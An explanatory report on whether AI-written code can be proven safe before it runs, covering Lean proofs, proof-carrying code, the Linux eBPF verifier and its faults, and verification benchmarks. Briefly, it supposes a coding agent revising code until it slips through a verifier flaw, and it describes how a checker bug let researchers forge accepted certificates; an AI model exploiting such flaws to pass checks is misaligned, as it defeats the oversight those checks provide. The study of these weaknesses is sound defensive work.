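# Whether AI-Generated Code Can Be Proven Safe Before It Runs, and What a Verification Standard Would Require

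## Background: tests, proofs and code written by AI agents

Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that a program does what a precise written specification requires on every input the specification covers. It is one of the formal methods, a term that NIST (2017), the US standards institute, applies to all software analysis based on mathematics and logic, from type checking to proofs of correctness. Researchers began building the tools in the 1960s, but few programmers ever used them because the proofs took too much work. For example, verifying the 8,700 lines of C code in the seL4 operating-system kernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*).

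AI models now write much of the new code at large software companies, faster than people can review it. They have also become fairly good at writing proofs. This raises the question of whether a model's code could come with a proof of its safety that someone checks before the code runs.

### How a coding agent works, and where a check can sit

A coding agent is an AI model combined with an ordinary program that carries out the model's tool calls, such as running a shell command. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's agent. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model outputs either a final message or a tool call. If it outputs a tool call, the program executes it, appends the result to the text so far and queries the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a final message, which may take hundreds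 of tool calls. The main product is usually the files the agent has written or edited, and the final message only describes them.

A check on those files can sit in three places:

- Before merging, when the change is about to enter the code base that other people build on. Human review happens here, and so do most automated tests.
- Before deployment, when the assembled software, with its libraries and settings, is about to reach servers or customers.
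- Before execution, when nobody has yet run the code anywhere.

Checking code before running it hardly mattered with human programmers, because they ran their own drafts on their own machines and knew roughly what was in them. An agent also runs its drafts as it works, often long before any reviewer sees them. Testing alone cannot provide a check before execution, because a test runs the code. Codex relies on a sandbox, which limits the files and network a command can reach, and on rules for when to ask the user's permission. Bolin adds that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits. Proofs are appealing here in large part because they do not require running the program.

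### A function with one wrong answer

Cryptographic code does much of its arithmetic modulo a prime number Q, keeping only the remainder after division by Q. ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers, uses Q = 3329. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) explain their method in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* using a tiny function, simplified from the ML-KEM code in Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt. The function takes a number x below 2Q and returns its remainder modulo Q.

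It does so without dividing, because division is slow and on some processors its timing can leak secrets. Instead the function multiplies x by a constant R = 1,290,168, which is 2^32/Q rounded up, and shifts the product right by 32 bits. The shift has the same effect as dividing by 2^32 and throwing away the fraction. In symbols:

quotient = (x · R) >> 32

result = x − quotient · Q

The quotient is 0 for any product below 2^32 (4,294,967,296) and 1 from there up to but not including 2^33. The last column below shows the result if the programmer or agent rounds R down to 1,290,167 instead of up.

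| x | x · 1,290,168 | quotient | result | result with R = 1,290,167 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3328 | 4,293,679,104 | 0 | 3328 | 3328 |
| 3329 | 4,294,969,272 | 1 | 0 | 3329 (wrong) |
| 5000 | 6,450,840,000 | 1 | 1671 | 1671 |

With the smaller constant, 3329 · R is 4,294,965,943, which is 1,353 short of 2^32, so the quotient is 0 and the function returns 3329 instead of 0. Of the 6,658 allowed inputs, only 3329 gives a wrong result. Nothing crashes, but later code that requires a number below Q receives Q. Off-by-one errors at this boundary also occur in practice. In SymCrypt's ML-KEM code, Ho and colleagues found a run-time assertion that an intermediate value is always below Q, and their proof agent produced a case in which it equals Q.

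### What a check says about the inputs nobody tried

*Testing* runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers. A hundred inputs drawn at random from the allowed range miss the fault above about 98.5% of the time. A 95% chance of catching it requires about 20,000 random draws, three times the number of allowed inputs. A careful tester would find it at once by trying 3328, 3329 and 3330, because she knows that faults are common at boundaries. But a program that passes its tests can still be wrong on any input that was not tested.

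*Fuzzing* generates inputs automatically and in bulk, usually favouring inputs that reach parts of the code no earlier input reached. This works well on programs with many branches. The reduction function has no branches, so the first input covers every line and coverage cannot guide the fuzzer after that. Fuzzing also needs a way to recognise a wrong answer when the program does not crash. When engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) fuzzed a version of the Aurora database that splits data over many machines, they ran random queries and compared the answers with those from the version that does not split data, according to Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*.

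*Static analysis* examines the program text without running it. The crudest kind searches for suspicious patterns; it is fast, but it raises many false alarms and gives little confidence. A more thorough kind, abstract interpretation, calculates with ranges of values. On the reduction function, it would find that x lies between 0 and 6,657 and that quotient · Q lies between 0 and 3,329. If it tracks only ranges, it must conclude that the subtraction could go as low as −3,329 and warn that the unsigned type cannot hold the result. The warning is false because the quotient is 1 only when x is at least 3,329, but the ranges don't record that connection. Such an analysis is a *sound check*, meaning that it never accepts a program that lacks the property being checked, though it may reject programs that have it. It covers untried inputs, but it checks only a narrow property, here the absence of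 run-time errors. The version with the wrong R has that property too, even though it gives wrong answers, because rounding R down can never make the quotient too large and so the subtraction never underflows.

*Model checking* explores every state that a system, or a simplified model of it, can reach. When AWS changed its S3 storage service so that a read always returns the latest write, the team modeled the protocol in a language called P and ran a checker on the model, which helped them remove several design bugs early. Such a check covers cases in the model that no test has tried, but it does not by itself cover the program that engineers then write from the model. AWS later built a second tool to check logs of the running system against the model. Model checkers that work directly on code commonly limit the number of loop iterations or the size of the data, and their results then hold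 only within those limits.

*Deductive proof* uses the program text to show that a property holds for all inputs. For the reduction function, the proof has two cases. If x is at most 3328, then x · R is at most 4,293,679,104, which is below 2^32, so the quotient is 0 and the result is x. If x is between 3329 and 6657, then x · R is between 4,294,969,272 and 8,588,648,376. Both bounds lie between 2^32 and 2^33, so the quotient is 1 and the result is x − Q. In both cases the result is the remainder. Because x · R increases with x, three multiplications are enough to cover all 6,658 inputs. With the smaller R, the lower bound in the second case falls below 2^32, so the proof fails at x = 3329, where the program also fails.

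A laptop can try all 6,658 inputs in well under a second, and as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* observes, trying every input of a finite set does prove a function correct on that set. Nobody needs a proof assistant for this function on this range, but most ranges are too large to test this way. The function's argument is a 64-bit number, and running through all 2^64 values at a billion a second would take about 585 years. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, made the same point with a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. It had 2^54 possible inputs and took some tens of microseconds over each, so a full test would have needed more than 10,000 years. This led to his much-quoted remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. More important for this report, he argued that no convincing demonstration of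 a mechanism's correctness is possible as long as one treats it as a black box, so one has to look inside and reason from its structure. He also noted that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with probability of roughly p^N. For a thousand components at 99.9% each, that is 37%.

### Specifications, obligations and the kernel

A proof needs a *specification*, which is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must or must not do. The specification of a single function usually has two parts. The *precondition* is what must be true of the input, here that x is below 2Q. The *postcondition* is what must be true of the output whenever the precondition holds, here that the output equals the remainder of x modulo Q.

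The proof does not cover calls that break the precondition. In this example the precondition is stricter than necessary, because the function gives correct answers far beyond 2Q. It first fails at x = 2,173,836, where the quotient is one too high and the subtraction goes below zero. A programmer who tested a few values above the limit could wrongly conclude that it was a formality, and might not discover the mistake for a long time.

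Loops call for one more idea, since the number of rounds may depend on the input and nobody can follow them all. A *loop invariant* is a statement that is true before the first round and that every round leaves true. Dijkstra's notes contain a fragment that serves well here. It keeps two numbers, r and dd. Each round halves dd and then, if dd is no larger than r, subtracts dd from r. Dijkstra shows that if r was at least 0 and less than dd before the round, the same holds after it. Take x = 20,000, and start with r = x and dd = 8Q = 26,632:

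- Round one halves dd to 13,316 and leaves r at 6,684.
- Round two halves dd to 6,658 and leaves r at 26.
- Round three halves dd to 3,329, which is more than 26, so r stays put.

The loop stops when dd reaches Q. By the invariant, r is then below Q, and since the loop has only subtracted multiples of Q, r must be the remainder. The same reasoning holds for any starting x, however many rounds the loop takes. A separate, short proof establishes that the loop stops (dd halves each round until it reaches Q).

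A *proof obligation* is a statement in such an argument that someone has to prove. A loop typically has three: the invariant holds at the start, each iteration preserves it, and when the loop ends, the invariant implies the postcondition. Lean's *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen* shows a tool that generates such obligations from the program and labels each with its origin.

Many obligations are routine arithmetic, and an *SMT solver*, a program such as Z3 or cvc5, can settle them without human help. It looks for values that would make the obligation false. The obligation is proved if the solver shows that no such values exist, and any it finds are a counterexample. For the function with the wrong R, the only possible counterexample is x = 3329. The solver may also run out of time, which leaves the obligation neither proved nor disproved.

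Where solvers give up, a person or an AI model writes the proof in a *proof assistant*, a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that checks each step. Ho and colleagues use Lean. A tool named Aeneas first translates the Rust function into a Lean function, `reduce`, which either returns a number or fails if any step leaves the 64-bit range. The theorem about it has seven lines:

1. `@[step]` stores the finished theorem, so that proofs about other functions that call `reduce` can use it without going back into the code.
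2. `theorem reduce.spec` gives the theorem its name.
3. `(x : U64)` introduces x as an unsigned 64-bit number, with no particular value. Whatever follows holds for every such number.
4. `(h : x.val < 2 * Q.val) :` is the precondition, with the label h. The suffix `.val` turns a machine number into an ordinary whole number of unlimited size, so the arithmetic in the theorem cannot itself overflow.
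5. `reduce x {| (r : U64) => r.val = x.val % Q.val |} := by` is the postcondition. Running `reduce` on x succeeds, and the number r that comes back equals the remainder of x modulo Q. The statement ends at `:=` and the proof begins.
6. `unfold reduce` replaces the name of the function with its body.
7. `step* <;> scalar_tac` goes through the body one operation at a time, then applies a procedure for arithmetic to whatever remains.

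Three obligations remain for that procedure: the second multiplication does not overflow, the subtraction does not go below zero, and the result satisfies the postcondition. It proves all three automatically. If R were rounded down, the third would be false at x = 3329, so no valid proof of it could exist.

Lines 6 and 7 consist of tactics, which are programs that construct proofs and, like other programs, can have bugs. Lean therefore requires every tactic to produce a full proof in a small core logic. The *kernel*, a minimal part of Lean that only checks such proofs, then accepts or rejects it. A faulty tactic can fail to find a proof, but it should not be able to get a false one accepted. The kernel checks an AI agent's proof in the same way as a tactic's output. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes this division of labour, with agents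 proposing proofs and Lean checking them. Kleppmann argues that it makes proof one of the best uses for language models, because the only consequence of a hallucinated proof is that the model has to try again.

However, the kernel checks only whether the proof is valid, not whether the theorem was worth proving. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. If line 5 said only that r is below 2Q, the kernel would accept a proof of that for the correct function, for the one with the wrong R, and for a function that returns x unchanged.

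### The argument in four premises

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the simplest account of how proofs could make agent-written code trustworthy. A model writes a program and a proof, a proof assistant checks the proof, and a compiler that has itself been proved correct translates the program into machine code. The user then has to trust only the specification and the checker. Ho and colleagues, who work on code that ships in a product, also trust the ordinary Rust compiler, the translation from Rust to Lean, and their hand-written models of certain processor instructions, and they rely on every caller to respect the preconditions.

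Put in general form, the claim is that one can know a piece of agent-written code to be safe before it runs, provided that four things are true:

1. Someone can write down the safety that people want as a formal property. For `reduce` this took one line. It is much less clear what the line would be for a program that handles a company's email.
2. Someone, or some machine, can find a proof at a bearable cost.
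3. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
4. The program that runs is the program the proof is about, and it runs in an environment that meets the proof's assumptions. A caller that hands `reduce` the number 2,173,836 breaks this premise, however sound the theorem.

The argument needs all four, but their failures are not equally visible. If a proof takes too much work to produce, there is no proof, and everyone can see that. If the property is the wrong one, the checker has a flaw, or the running program differs from the one in the theorem, a proof exists and the tools report success, but the code may still be unsafe.

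## Which safety properties can be settled before a program runs

Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem and Rice's 1951 theorem limit what anyone can prove about code before it runs. The two theorems rule out less than people suppose when, as often happens, they cite them as reasons to doubt that code can be proven safe in advance.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program p and any input x, always finishes, and correctly determines whether p would ever stop on x. No such procedure exists. If one did, called H, someone could use it to write a program D that takes the text of a program p and checks whether p stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H returns yes and stops if H returns no. When D runs on its own text, H's answer about D is therefore wrong either way.

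Rice's theorem extends this to almost every question about what programs compute. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs (counting "never returns" as an outcome), and at least one program has it and at least one lacks it, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The `reduce` function from the last section shows why. Let the property be "returns the remainder modulo 3329 for every x below 6658". Given any program a and input i, build a new program t that first runs a on i, throws the result away, and then returns the remainder of x. If a stops on i, t has the property. If a runs forever, t never returns anything and lacks it. So anyone who could decide the property for every program could also solve the halting problem. The general proof puts any program that has the property in place of the remainder function.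 (If a program that never returns happens to have the property, the proof works with its opposite.)

Rice's theorem does not cover "never reads outside its memory", because two programs can compute the same function while only one of them reads out of bounds. But the same reduction from the halting problem shows that this property is undecidable too. Given a program a and an input i, we can build a program t that runs a on i inside an interpreter that makes no bad accesses, and then reads one byte past the end of an array. This t is memory-safe exactly when a never stops on i.

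Both theorems assume unlimited memory. A real machine has finite memory, so one could in principle follow a program until it stops or its state repeats, but even one kilobyte has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out a procedure that handles every program, always finishes and never errs. They still allow a check that never accepts an unsafe program but may reject safe ones. Rejecting every program would meet that standard, so a useful check must also accept enough safe programs to be worth running.

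A sound check that always finishes must reject some safe programs. Otherwise it would decide exactly which programs are safe, which the theorems prove impossible. It must reject infinitely many safe programs, because if there were only finitely many, its maintainers could make the check exact by listing them as exceptions.

Asking the author for a proof helps a lot, because checking a finished proof is mechanical. But under any fixed set of sound proof rules, some memory-safe program has no proof. If every safe program had one, a machine could decide memory safety, which no machine can do for every program. It would search all possible proofs while also searching all inputs and running times for a bad access, and one of the two searches would always succeed. Safe programs that cannot be proven safe are contrived, however. When ordinary code lacks a proof, it is almost always because nobody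 has found one or wanted to pay for it.

A verifier only has to handle the programs submitted to it, and an author whose safe program it rejects can write another that does the same job. Human programmers dislike doing this, but a coding agent can do it many times in an afternoon, so false rejections should be less of a problem when agents write the code. The University of Arizona's *Acutis*, which the university offers for licensing, is built around this cycle of checking and rewriting. The AI model declares the security-relevant behaviour of the code it has written, and the tool checks the declarations and blocks whatever it cannot prove safe. The university reports zero false alarms and zero misses in internal tests on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, but no sound check that always finishes could have zero false alarms across all programs.

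### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee worked out in the 1990s how a computer can run a stranger's code on the strength of a proof. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996), they use the example of an operating-system kernel that keeps a table with one entry per user process. Each entry has two words, a tag and a data word. A process may install its own machine code in the kernel to read its entry, and this code may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. The procedure goes as follows:

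1. The kernel's designers publish a *safety policy*. It contains a precondition, a set of axioms, and a procedure that turns any program into a logical statement, the *safety predicate*. If the predicate holds, the program makes no forbidden access. The precondition here is that register r0 holds the address of the process's own entry, that the code may read both words, and that it may write the second if the tag is not zero.
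2. The producer writes the code, computes its safety predicate, and proves that the predicate follows from the precondition.
3. The producer sends the code and the proof together.
4. The kernel computes the predicate again from the code it has received and checks that the proof proves that predicate.
5. If so, the kernel loads the code and runs it as often as it likes, with no further checks.

A program for this service might have four instructions:

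- (a) Load the tag, at address r0, into r1.
- (b) If r1 is zero, jump to (d).
- (c) Store r1 in the data word, at address r0 + 8.
- (d) Return.

The computation of the predicate works backwards from instruction (d), which requires nothing. Instruction (c) requires permission to write at r0 + 8, but because of (b), the program needs that permission only if r1 is not zero. Instruction (a) requires permission to read at r0 and sets r1 to the tag. The resulting predicate is that the code may read at r0 and, if the tag is not zero, may write at r0 + 8. The precondition contains both parts, so the proof is very short.

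If an attacker deletes (b) in transit, the kernel's predicate becomes "the code may read at r0 and may write at r0 + 8", with no condition. Neither the enclosed proof nor any other can prove this, because the tag may be zero. If the attacker instead changes (c) to store r0 in place of r1, the predicate stays the same and the proof still passes. The altered code is as safe for the kernel as the original, though it no longer does what its author wanted. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) makes the general point that most tampering causes validation to fail, and that any altered code that still passes also obeys the policy.

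This is why a proof spares the kernel's designers from having to trust a program's author, whether that is a careful engineer, a criminal or a language model. They still have to trust the policy and the code that checks proofs against it. A cryptographic signature establishes only who produced a program, and trusted people make mistakes too.

Necula and Lee tried the method on network packet filters, small programs that decide which packets to keep. They generated all the proofs automatically, and each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check and needed checking only once. But the filters had no loops, and Necula and Lee called automating proofs for programs in general one of the most serious obstacles to practical use. They also mention a workaround that would suit agents well. If a proof is too hard, the producer can add a run-time check that makes the proof easier but slows the program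 somewhat.

### The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier

Linux has checked some programs before execution on a large scale for years, though mostly without proofs from the programs' authors. eBPF lets users load small programs into the running kernel, for example to process network traffic or trace system activity. The kernel's *verifier* first analyses each program's bytecode (the compiled form) and rejects the program if the analysis fails. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists what the verifier is meant to guarantee: no bad memory accesses, no confusion of data types, the release of every lock and resource, termination, no undefined behaviour such as division by zero, and no stack overflow.

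The kernel's documentation, *eBPF verifier*, describes how the verifier follows the paths through a program and records, for each register, the type of value it holds and the bounds on that value. The verifier rejects a program that begins by copying register R2, because nothing has written to R2 yet. Where a program tests whether a register's value is greater than 8, the verifier records a minimum of 9 on the branch where it is and a maximum of 8 on the other. If it reaches an instruction in a state covered by one it has already accepted there, it skips the rest of that path.

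The verifier rejects many safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example with an 800-byte buffer. A first call writes between 0 and 800 bytes at the start of the buffer and returns the number written, u. A second call starts at position u and writes at most 800 − u bytes. The second write can never go past byte 800, since u + (800 − u) = 800. But the verifier keeps only a range for each value, 0 to 800 for both the start and the length, so it concludes that the write may reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program. The range analysis of `reduce` gave a false warning for the same reason.

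Jia and colleagues searched the histories of popular eBPF projects and found 72 commits in which developers had changed a program to get it past the verifier. The original program was safe in all 72 cases. In 27 cases the program was too large or complex for the verifier's limits, and in 22 the developers had to get the compiler to produce bytecode that the verifier could analyze. Such changes left one project with seven programs instead of the two it needed.

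Proof-carrying code has now come back as a remedy. *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025) is a proposed set of kernel patches that changes what the verifier does when a check fails. The verifier writes out the exact condition under which the program would misbehave, instead of rejecting the program immediately. It sends the condition to an ordinary program outside the kernel, where an SMT solver looks for a proof that the condition can never hold. The kernel then checks that proof. The solvers have more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel has to trust only the checker, which has about 5,000. With this addition, 403 of 512 previously rejected programs passed. The proof for the 800-byte buffer has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

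### Faults in the verifier

A sound method can have an unsound implementation, and the eBPF verifier is large and changes with every kernel release. *CVE-2026-72111 Detail* (US National Vulnerability Database, 2026) describes a typical fault. When a program loads the return value of a security hook into a register, the verifier should discard the register's old bounds and record the range of values the hook can return. Instead, it kept only the overlap of the two ranges. If the register had held 0 and the hook could return anything from −4095 to 0, the overlap would be 0, so the verifier would treat the value as 0 whatever the hook returned. An attacker could use the difference between the assumed and actual values to get around the memory checks. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53081* describes a fault in path skipping, in which the verifier could wrongly treat a new state as already covered.

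Researchers have begun to check the verifier itself. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) describes Agni, a tool that translates the verifier's C code for tracking values into logical formulas and uses them to check whether the tracking is sound. Agni's developers ran it on 16 kernel versions, and kernel developers now run it in their regular tests. Both of the faults above seem to lie outside the arithmetic that Agni checks.

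The new proof checker also had bugs, and Cai and colleagues found 13 of them while trying to formalise it. One rule for simplifying products could produce a false equation because it ignored overflow. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, for example, 64 × 2 gives −128. They used this flaw to forge a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted as a refutation of any condition, even one that is always true. They then wrote a replacement and proved in Lean, with help from AI tools, that it accepts only valid certificates. It gives the same results as the old checker on 1,588 real program files, runs faster, and rejects the forgeries.

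The eBPF verifier gives less protection than proof-carrying code promises on paper. Jia and colleagues point out that eBPF no longer aims to serve unprivileged users and that its safety model covers programming errors, not attacks. Red Hat rated the verifier's fault only moderate because only the administrator can load eBPF programs on its system. The best-known check before execution thus mostly protects administrators from their own mistakes. Agent-written code falls somewhere between error and attack. Usually nobody means harm, but an agent that keeps revising its program until the verifier accepts it may stumble on a fault in the verifier that no honest programmer would have found.

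*eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collected known eBPF vulnerabilities and found the largest share in the runtime, the kernel code that eBPF programs call and share data with. Fewer were in the verifier or the compiler that produces machine code. Programs that pass the verifier can also have bugs that it does not check for. *Heimdall* (2026) lists nine classes of these bugs. For example, a program may ask the kernel to copy data into a buffer, ignore the error code when the copy fails, and then use whatever was in the buffer. Across 115 programs, the Heimdall system found and fixed 137 unchecked return values of this sort. The verifier worked as designed in those cases, because every access was to memory that the program was allowed to use.

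WebAssembly, a bytecode that browsers run, relies on a simpler check. Before running a module, the browser makes one pass over it and checks types: each instruction's operands on the stack must have the right type, each jump must go to a permitted place, and each variable must exist. This also rejects harmless programs. If a function is declared to return an integer and one branch leaves a fraction, validation fails even when the condition is a constant and that branch can never run. Validation does not prove that memory accesses stay in bounds, so the browser checks them at run time and stops the program when an access falls outside its assigned memory. Inside that memory, a faulty program can still overwrite its own data, which may harm its user even though the host is safe.

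### A ladder of properties

"Safe" therefore needs a more precise definition. The table orders the common definitions roughly by how much one must assume about the world outside the program.

| Property | Can one state it formally? | Model it needs | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Yes, once for all programs | Which memory a program may touch | Rust's compiler (outside `unsafe` code), the eBPF verifier |
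| Absence of run-time errors | Yes, once for all programs | The language's rules for every operation | Astrée, SPARK |
| Functional correctness | Yes, anew for each program | The full meaning of the language | Dafny, Lean, Rocq, Isabelle |
| Secrecy and information flow | Yes, once someone has marked what is secret | What an observer can see of a run | Jif, Isabelle |
| Constant-time execution | Yes | What the hardware reveals through timing | ct-verif, Jasmin |
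| Protocol-level security | Yes | An attacker's powers, often also a hard mathematical problem | ProVerif, Tamarin, EasyCrypt |
| Permitted effects | Yes, as a list of allowed operations | What each system call does | Effect type systems, the eBPF verifier's function lists |
| No harm in the world | Only for harms that one can define and measure | The program's surroundings, including people | None in general |

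The properties in the first two rows can be checked without writing a specification for the particular program, which makes them the obvious starting point for checking agent-written code in bulk. Functional correctness and the rows after it require somebody to write down what the program is supposed to do, and that specification can itself be wrong.

Computer scientists also sort properties by what it takes to refute them. A *safety property*, in their narrow sense, is one that a finite stretch of a single run can refute. "Never writes past the end of the buffer" is an example, since a violation happens at a particular step. A *liveness property* is one that no finite stretch can refute, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", because the answer might still come. A *hyperproperty* is a claim about the set of all runs, and refuting it may require comparing several. "The secret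 key does not influence the log file" is an example, because checking it requires knowing what the program would have written with a different key.

A monitor can stop a program that is about to break a safety property, so a sandbox is often an easier alternative to a proof. Monitoring can't enforce liveness this way, and monitoring a single run can't in general establish a hyperproperty, so proofs add most for these two kinds of property. In practice, people often replace a liveness claim with a stronger safety claim, such as "answers within 1,000 steps". To prove that a key has no influence on public outputs, they can reason about two copies of the program with different keys and the same public inputs, and show that the public outputs always agree.

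Requiring a program to reveal nothing about its secrets is usually too strict. A login program has to reveal whether the password entered was right, and that depends on the stored password. So someone has to decide which leaks to permit, and the proof then has to rule out all others.

*Constant-time execution* means that a program's timing reveals nothing about its secrets. In the usual model, the attacker sees which branches the program takes, which memory addresses it accesses, and often the inputs of slow instructions such as division. `reduce` is constant-time in this model because it multiplies, shifts and subtracts in the same order for every x. A version that used a division instruction would compute the same remainders but might not be constant-time, so functional correctness does not imply constant time. A constant-time result holds only if the processor leaks no more than the model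 allows.

Protocol-level security concerns an exchange between several parties. For ML-KEM, the claim is roughly that an attacker who sees all the messages cannot tell the agreed key from random bits, except with tiny probability. The proofs show that anyone who could tell them apart could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. Nobody has proved that it is hard, so the theorem has to assume it.

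Many people who worry about agent-written code are concerned with its effects, such as which files a program deletes, which servers it contacts, and whom it writes to. Limits on these effects are, up to a point, easier to prove than functional correctness. The eBPF verifier, for example, allows socket filters to call one set of kernel functions and tracing programs another, and it rejects any program that calls a function outside its set. For the program that handles a company's email, one could prove that it sends messages only to addresses in the company directory by examining every place where it sends something. But this would not prove that the messages themselves are appropriate, since the program could still send every employee's salary to every other employee.

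### Guarantees about the world

Some researchers want to prove even the kind of property in the last row. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that powerful AI systems should provably meet human requirements, and that AI will soon make the necessary proofs feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues generalized the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their sense, a guaranteed safe system needs a *world model*, which describes how the system's surroundings respond to its actions; a *safety specification*, which describes the outcomes wanted; and a *verifier*, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

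Applied to code, this is proof-carrying code with a bigger precondition. It would have to describe a hospital or a power grid, rather than one table entry as the kernel's precondition did.

Andrew Dickson (2024) objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody has such a description. Proofs work on systems with complete and explicit rules. We have no usable rules of this kind for chemistry, biology or human behaviour, and even if we did, we could not measure the starting conditions well enough to derive strong guarantees. On this view, a proof of "no harm" would apply only to a model and would not rule out harm from whatever the model left out.

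The main reply in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is that the world model does not have to be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and the use, and where possible it should overestimate what could happen. This is entirely convincing for some programs. Suppose a program controls the inlet valve of a tank 100 cm deep. It reads the level once a second and starts to close the valve when the reading reaches 90 cm. Assume the sensor is off by at most 2 cm, the level rises by at most 2 cm a second, and the valve takes at most 2 seconds to close. At the last reading below 90 cm, the true level was below 92 cm. A second later it is below 94 cm, and when the valve has closed it is below 98 cm. The tank therefore cannot overflow, and the proof needs only those three limits, not a theory of fluids. However, if someone later installs a pump that raises the level by 4 cm a second,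 the same calculation gives 104 cm, so the program is no longer safe, even though the proof is still valid under its original assumptions.

Both sides have a point. For code, the disagreement is about whether a few numerical limits can accurately describe a program's surroundings over time. Engineers can often set such limits for valves, motors and voltages, but someone then has to keep checking that they still hold.

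Where nobody can write the model by hand, an agent might learn one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models that can be formally analysed and whose error can be measured. This is still largely a research programme, and error measured in some situations may differ elsewhere. Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that good predictions are not enough to make a world model safe to rely on, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates.

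Others keep the machine-checked proof but narrow the claim it supports. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose that an AI system attach a proof to each answer, such as a tax calculation, showing that the answer follows from signed inputs under a published rule. They explicitly exclude whether the inputs are authentic and whether the rule is correct. That seems honest, and it makes the claim much closer to functional correctness than to the absence of harm.

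Overestimating can also rule out useful programs, a problem that the replies to Dickson tend to omit. A cautious model of a tank still lets useful programs through, but a cautious model of the people who read a company's email would have to allow that almost any message might lead someone to do harm. A sound check built on that model would reject every program that sends mail.

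## What AI agents have proved so far, and at what cost

The second premise is that a person or a machine can find a proof at a bearable cost. This was false for nearly all software until about 2025. Two proofs that experts wrote by hand give an idea of the cost.

Verifying the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day and 23 lines of proof for every line of C. If a person-year costs $200,000, each line of C cost about $460 to verify. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C program allows. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts CompCert's first verified version at 42,000 lines of Rocq and about three person-years of work, spread over five years.

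seL4 was expensive even by the standards of the field. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives 3 to 10 lines of proof per line of code as common in published projects. Even at that rate, he notes, verification has stayed with kernels, compilers, cryptography and systems that decide who may access what.

### What the benchmarks measure

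*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) coined *vericoding* for having a model generate code together with a machine-checked proof that the code meets a given formal specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus adds a verifier to Rust. Both send most proof obligations to an SMT solver, while in Lean the model has to supply more of the proof itself.

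Most tasks are to write a single function, such as one that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of 0s and 1s with the lowest digit first. The specification defines the value of such a list and requires the output to be a list of 0s and 1s whose value is the sum. For 3 + 1, the inputs are [1, 1] and [1, 0], and both [0, 0, 1] and [0, 0, 1, 0] are valid outputs because the specification allows extra zeros at the end. A function that converts both lists to ordinary numbers, adds them and converts the result back would also pass.

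The models usually had five attempts per task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. Off-the-shelf models of 2025 solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. SMT solvers probably explain much of this ranking, but the task sets also differ. Nearly two thirds of the usable Lean tasks come from a collection with no counterpart in the other two languages. About 1,600 of the 12,504 specifications failed compilation or quality checks. A sample of the specifications that models had translated from one language to another still contained a handful that a trivial program could satisfy.

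Bursuc and colleagues also report that success on an older, easier kind of task, where the model only has to verify a given Dafny program, rose from 68% to 96% in a year. The 96% includes every task that at least one of several models solved. The best single model reached about 89%.

These scores are now out of date. The table gives the best results of 2026 on four other benchmarks, next to those of earlier published systems.

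| Benchmark | Task | Earlier systems | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA (189 tasks) | Write a function and prove it correct | 130, 176 | 189 |
| AlgoVeri (77) | The same for harder algorithms | 48, 65 | 76 |
| NTP4VC (600) | Prove obligations from real verified projects | none listed | 589, and 11 shown to be false |
| VeriSoftBench (100 of its 500) | Prove obligations inside existing Lean projects | 65, 69, 94 | 100 |

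The first three rows come from *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models both as ordinary coding agents and inside the MAESTRO system. The system runs several copies of a model in parallel on different parts of a proof. When a copy fails, it reports the reason, such as a missing fact or a false lemma, and a coordinator with access to the whole proof can discard an entire branch of the plan. The system improved results a great deal in research mathematics but less in software, where there was little room to improve. Every ordinary agent solved all 189 VERINA tasks, which are also a source for the vericoding benchmark. On AlgoVeri, the ordinary agents solved 69 to 71 tasks, and MAESTRO solved 4 to 7 more.

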